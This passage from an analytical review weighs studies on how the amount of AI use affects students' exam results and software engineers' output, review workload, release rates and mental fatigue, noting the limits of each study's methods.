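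The author also looked for effects at the top and bottom of the range, in case ChatGPT helped some students and harmed others, but these were small too. Benefits to some students could still offset harm to others within each range, since a strong student who uses AI to skip her reading and one who uses it to understand her reading would both count towards the same percentage.

The ratio measures the share of ChatGPT use that is for school, not the amount. A city with many office workers who use ChatGPT all summer will have a low ratio even if its teenagers use it every day. College students also stop studying in the summer, and their use is weak evidence about high schools, although some of the analyses include the number of college students.

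The method stopped working in 2025, when the summer dip disappeared from the data. The author attributes this to personal use of ChatGPT growing much faster than use for work or study, and cites research in which the share of messages about work, including schoolwork, fell from 47% to 27% in a year. The main results therefore cover only 2023 and 2024, when students had less experience with chatbots and the chatbots were less capable than today's.

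The author had expected to find some harm and suggests three possible reasons for the result. Students may use AI to avoid work less often than people assume, they may catch up before an important test, or the work they avoid may not have taught them much. The third explanation would count against homework, but it would also suggest that teachers have less to fear from AI.

### Grades and examinations

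Grades can improve without students learning more. The regional study describes research by Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd, who used records of 36,000 students at an Israeli university from 2018 to 2024. They compared courses where AI could easily do the work with other courses, before and after ChatGPT's release. Grades in the first group rose by about 1 point out of 100, and by 2.5 points among students near the bottom. But students who did better in those courses did not do better in later courses where AI was less useful.

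The Star mentions a June 2026 study of 27,000 Chinese school students that found the same pattern. Those who used AI spent less time on homework and got better scores for it, but did significantly worse in exams. This fits the Turkish trial better than it fits the American regional data. Both results could be right if only some students do worse, because an area's average includes many who use AI little or carefully.

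Wecks and colleagues also found a loss, according to the regional study's review of earlier work. They used AI-detection software to identify which students in a college accounting course had used AI in their written work, and those students did much worse in the exam. This may be because weaker students were more likely to use AI. Detection software also makes mistakes, which would make the comparison less reliable.

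Reviews that pool many experiments report more positive results. Deng and colleagues (2025) combined studies from 2022 to 2024, most of them on college students, and found that AI tools largely improved performance. They also warned that many of the studies were small and tested students only at the end, so it is hard to know whether the groups started out equal.

Another review in *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications* reached similar conclusions but has since been retracted. The regional study mentions the retraction but gives no reason for it. The review's overall result, and any comparison it made between shorter and longer use, should not count as evidence until someone repeats the work. Even in a sound review, comparing short experiments with long ones could not easily show how much AI use is best, because they usually involve different students, subjects and tools.

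## Amount of AI use and results at work

Employers have better records of AI use than schools do. Software companies log every request their programmers make to an AI assistant and every change they make to the code, so researchers can compare weeks when the same person used AI heavily and lightly, instead of relying on what people remember. These records mostly measure how well programmers work with AI, because they can use it throughout.

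Extra use may stop adding to output because people cannot check everything the assistant produces, because supervising it tires them, or because the work has to wait for a step that AI does not speed up. Using AI less may help a tired worker get more done, but it would not help one who is waiting for a colleague's approval.

### Output in heavy and light weeks

Programmers save their changes as commits and submit finished work as pull requests, which a colleague usually reviews before they are added to the shared code. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks in 2025. It compared each engineer's weeks with that engineer's other weeks, after adjusting for time spent in coding software and web browsers.

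| Interactions with Copilot in a week | Pull requests, compared with the same engineer's weeks of no use |
|---|---|
| 1–41 | +21% |
| 42–164 | +39% |
| 165 or more | +41% |

As use increases, output rises quickly at first and then hardly at all, a pattern of diminishing returns. The data show no point where output starts to fall, but one could be missed because the top group combines engineers with 165 interactions and any who had thousands. The interaction count also includes suggestions that Copilot offered, so it partly reflects how much code an engineer was writing anyway.

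In a later Microsoft study of AI agents that carry out whole tasks from typed instructions, the gain kept rising with more use. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, found that, compared with their own weeks of no use, engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days and 50% more in weeks when they used one on five or more.

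Agents may be more useful than suggestions, but the measure also favours heavy use. An engineer can use an agent on five days only if she works five days, and in a week of no use she may have been on leave. The model adjusts for company-wide holidays but not for the hours each person worked. Microsoft employees carried out both studies, and the company sells Copilot and owns its maker, GitHub.

Counting tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, measures AI use more finely than counting days. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, linked the token use and commits of 404 engineers over five weeks at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, including AI ones. Engineers made about 10% more commits in weeks when they used twice as many tokens. In their model, commits are proportional to tokens raised to the power 0.13, so an engineer who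 usually makes 8 commits a week would make about 8.8 with twice the tokens and 10.8 with ten times as many.

The true gain in output from doubling AI use could be anywhere from 2% to 25%, so output would grow far less than use. This kind of curve can never turn down, so it can't show whether output starts to fall beyond some level of use. The engineers also chose how much to use AI, so the result does not show what would happen if a manager told them to use twice as much.

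Jellyfish, a company that sells software for analysing engineering teams, reports a similar pattern in its customers' data. In the first quarter of 2026, the fifth of developers who spent the least on tokens spent about $3 each and merged 11 pull requests on average. The top fifth spent $1,822 and merged 23. The additional 12 pull requests therefore cost about $150 each, if the spending produced them. But these are different developers, and the top fifth might have merged more even without AI.

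Even at $150 each, the extra pull requests may be good value. If a developer costs her employer $75 an hour and would have needed three hours to write one, the company saves money.

### Time to check the work

An AI assistant can write code much faster than a colleague can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

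AI may not have caused all of this rise. By comparing developers before and after they started using AI, and with coworkers in the same month, He and colleagues estimated that a developer's own AI use raised output about 1.5-fold. The rest of the rise happened for everyone at once, so it could have come from better shared tools or from something unrelated to AI.

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because it had more developers, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

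Human reviewers still did more work in total. For every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025, it had about 310 a year later. Reviewers commented on about 39 of the original 100 and about 65 of the 310. But the number that went through without a human comment rose from 61 to about 245.

Less human checking did not lead to a visible fall in quality. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) earlier changes fell slightly. However, someone has to notice a fault before reverting the change that caused it, and reviewers who approve code without comment may notice fewer faults. He et al. had no data on defects, outages or how hard the code would be to maintain, so they rule out a sudden drop in quality but not a gradual one. Automated reviewers may also have caught much of what people would have caught.

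Checking also takes up the time of people who did not use the AI, and a programmer's own records of the time she saved would not include it. In a separate JetBrains survey, 55% of the 299 employees who answered the question said they had handled colleagues' work that they suspected was AI-generated, which took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. Team leads reported this more often than others (73% against 50%).

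### Stages that AI does not speed up

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, through to the finished software. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

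| What the researchers counted | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases, the packaged versions users can install, rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. In the MIT Sloan article *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood quotes Demirer's advice to move people to the end of the process, where work piles up.

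The 180% rise in commits and the 30% rise in releases are not fully comparable. Agents that work alone cannot publish a release, as Eastwood explains, so the researchers did not estimate their effect on releases. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than 30%. The number of releases may also understate the benefit to users, because many teams release software on a fixed schedule. If a team releases a new version every month, more commits would make each version bigger without adding releases.

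A study of four software sites found that the number of new apps rose on the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores but changed little on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own staff.

Demirer and colleagues model each stage as a combination of what arrives from the stage before and the human effort added to it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If both count equally, the output of a single stage is:

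output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

In this model, A is the amount of work that arrives, such as code written with AI, and H is human effort. When both equal 1, output is 1. Doubling A alone raises output to 1.21, and quadrupling it raises output only to 1.25. However much A grows, output can't exceed 1.26 unless H also rises. If A and H both double, output doubles. More AI use has diminishing returns in this model, but it never lowers output.

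Demirer and colleagues measured the effect of adopting AI at several stages of work and found that less of the gain remained at each successive stage. They did not compare light and heavy users of the same tool, so this finding does not show diminishing returns to each hour of AI use.

He and colleagues found no such shrinkage because they counted output at only one stage. Pull requests doubled and the share of reverts did not rise, but they did not measure whether customers received more features or used them. Their results are compatible with Demirer and colleagues' data, in which pull requests rose by 150% and most of the gain disappeared only after the pull request stage.

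He and colleagues found that developers who used AI more had larger gains in output, as the study measured it. By the ninth month after adopting AI, the heaviest quarter of users had roughly tripled their output, average users had increased theirs by 5% to 26%, and light users had gained nothing. High output may also have led to heavier use, because people who write more code have more chances to use AI.

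Even here, returns on AI spending diminished. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. AI fees per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold.

### Fatigue from supervising AI

Supervising AI may also tire people so much that they do worse, which is the most direct way for more use to lower total output. The best-known evidence is a Boston Consulting Group and University of California, Riverside survey of 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports that excessive use or constant monitoring of AI can cause mental fatigue ("AI brain fry"), which can lead to more errors and make people want to quit.

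According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), the researchers measured brain fry by asking people whether they had ever experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond their cognitive capacity, and 14% of those who used AI said yes. This single yes-or-no question counts someone who had one bad afternoon the same as someone who felt exhausted every day. It also relies on people to decide for themselves that AI was the cause.

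The kind of AI use seems to matter as well as the amount. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, reports that people whose work with AI needed a lot of oversight, such as reading and interpreting generated text, put in 14% more mental effort and reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. In contrast, people who used AI to replace repetitive tasks had burnout scores 15% lower, according to The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits*.

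In the survey's best-known result, workers rated themselves more productive with two AI tools than with one, and the ratings peaked at three. Rogelberg reports that they fell among people who used four or more, while The Decoder reports a drop only among those who used more than four. This looks like an inverted U, and many employers could easily turn it into a rule that nobody should use more than three tools.

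The number of AI tools a person uses is a poor measure of how much they use AI, since a programmer who supervises one agent all day uses only one. The number also depends on the person's job. A marketing manager with five campaigns on five advertising platforms may use each platform's AI assistant and feel unproductive because she has too many campaigns, in which case taking away two of the assistants would not help her.

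People also misjudge their own productivity. Agarwal and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which developers took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025 but believed they had been faster. People who feel overwhelmed may instead underestimate how much they have finished.

The researchers surveyed people only once, so they could not tell whether anyone's productivity fell after adding a fourth tool. To find a turning point, they would have to randomly assign workers to use one, three or five tools for the same jobs, then have someone else count and grade the finished work. BCG also advises companies on AI projects, so it has a commercial interest in companies believing they need help to manage AI well.

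Not everyone finds supervising AI tiring. In the JetBrains survey, 31% of technical staff who used coding agents said this raised their mental load, while 51% said it lowered it. One respondent wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired." In a later BCG survey (2026), 41% of regular AI users reported a higher mental load, but 67% said AI had made their jobs more satisfying.

Some of the fatigue may come from doing more work. Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, studied a US technology company with about 200 employees for eight months. AI made the employees more productive but did not reduce their work, according to Axios' *AI boosts productivity for workers but could hurt them long-term, study finds* (2026). Rogelberg adds that the employees had less separation between work and the rest of their lives. Workers like these might recover by taking on fewer tasks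 while still using AI.

Records of working hours show a similar pattern but are harder to interpret. ActivTrak, which sells software that tracks employees' computer activity, compared 10,584 users in the 180 days before and after they adopted AI. Fortune (2026) reports that the time they spent on every job responsibility rose, by between 27% and 346%. People may have adopted AI because their workload was already growing, and the largest percentage may come from an activity that used to take only a few minutes a day. The figures also come from a vendor and measure hours, not how much people got done.

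### Falling returns and weaker thinking

Output per token would fall even if people were thinking as well as ever, because they start with the tasks that suit AI best and later uses save less time. Work can also be held up at other steps, as when a programmer's pull request waits for a reviewer. A fall in output per token therefore doesn't by itself show that people are relying on AI instead of thinking.

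Changes in the tools can also lower output per token. In the JetBrains data, engineers who switched to a newer model used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits. Most tokens are also not new work, because an agent resends the conversation so far to the model at every step. Long sessions therefore use many tokens even if the engineer asks for little.

Some AI use also produces work that doesn't show up in commits. In 89% of their evaluations of coding agents, technical staff at JetBrains reported using the agent that week for something other than coding, such as analysing data or planning. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that up to two fifths of token use does not vary with an engineer's commits that week. This use could be useful exploration or waste, and token counts don't show which. An engineer could spend a day using AI to work out why a design would fail, thinking hard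 and using many tokens without committing any code.

Rising output is also weak evidence that AI has not harmed people's thinking. A count of pull requests would not show whether the developers who doubled theirs had become worse at debugging without AI, as people who learned a new code library with AI did in Shen and Tamkin's experiment.

The estimated benefit of AI can even grow because people have lost skill. Suppose an engineer completes 10 pull requests a week with AI and 8 without it, a gain of 25%. If a year of heavy use reduces her unaided output to 5 while she still completes 10 with AI, the gain becomes 100%. A study comparing her weeks with and without AI would then measure a benefit four times as large, even though her output with AI has not changed.

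Researchers could look for this in the Microsoft records, since about a third of the weeks in Heilman and colleagues' study had no Copilot use. If heavy users' output in those weeks fell over time while light users' output did not, that would be a warning sign. But engineers choose which weeks to go without Copilot, and they may use another assistant instead. A company would learn more by giving randomly chosen heavy and light users the same debugging task without AI, then repeating the test with a new task a year later.
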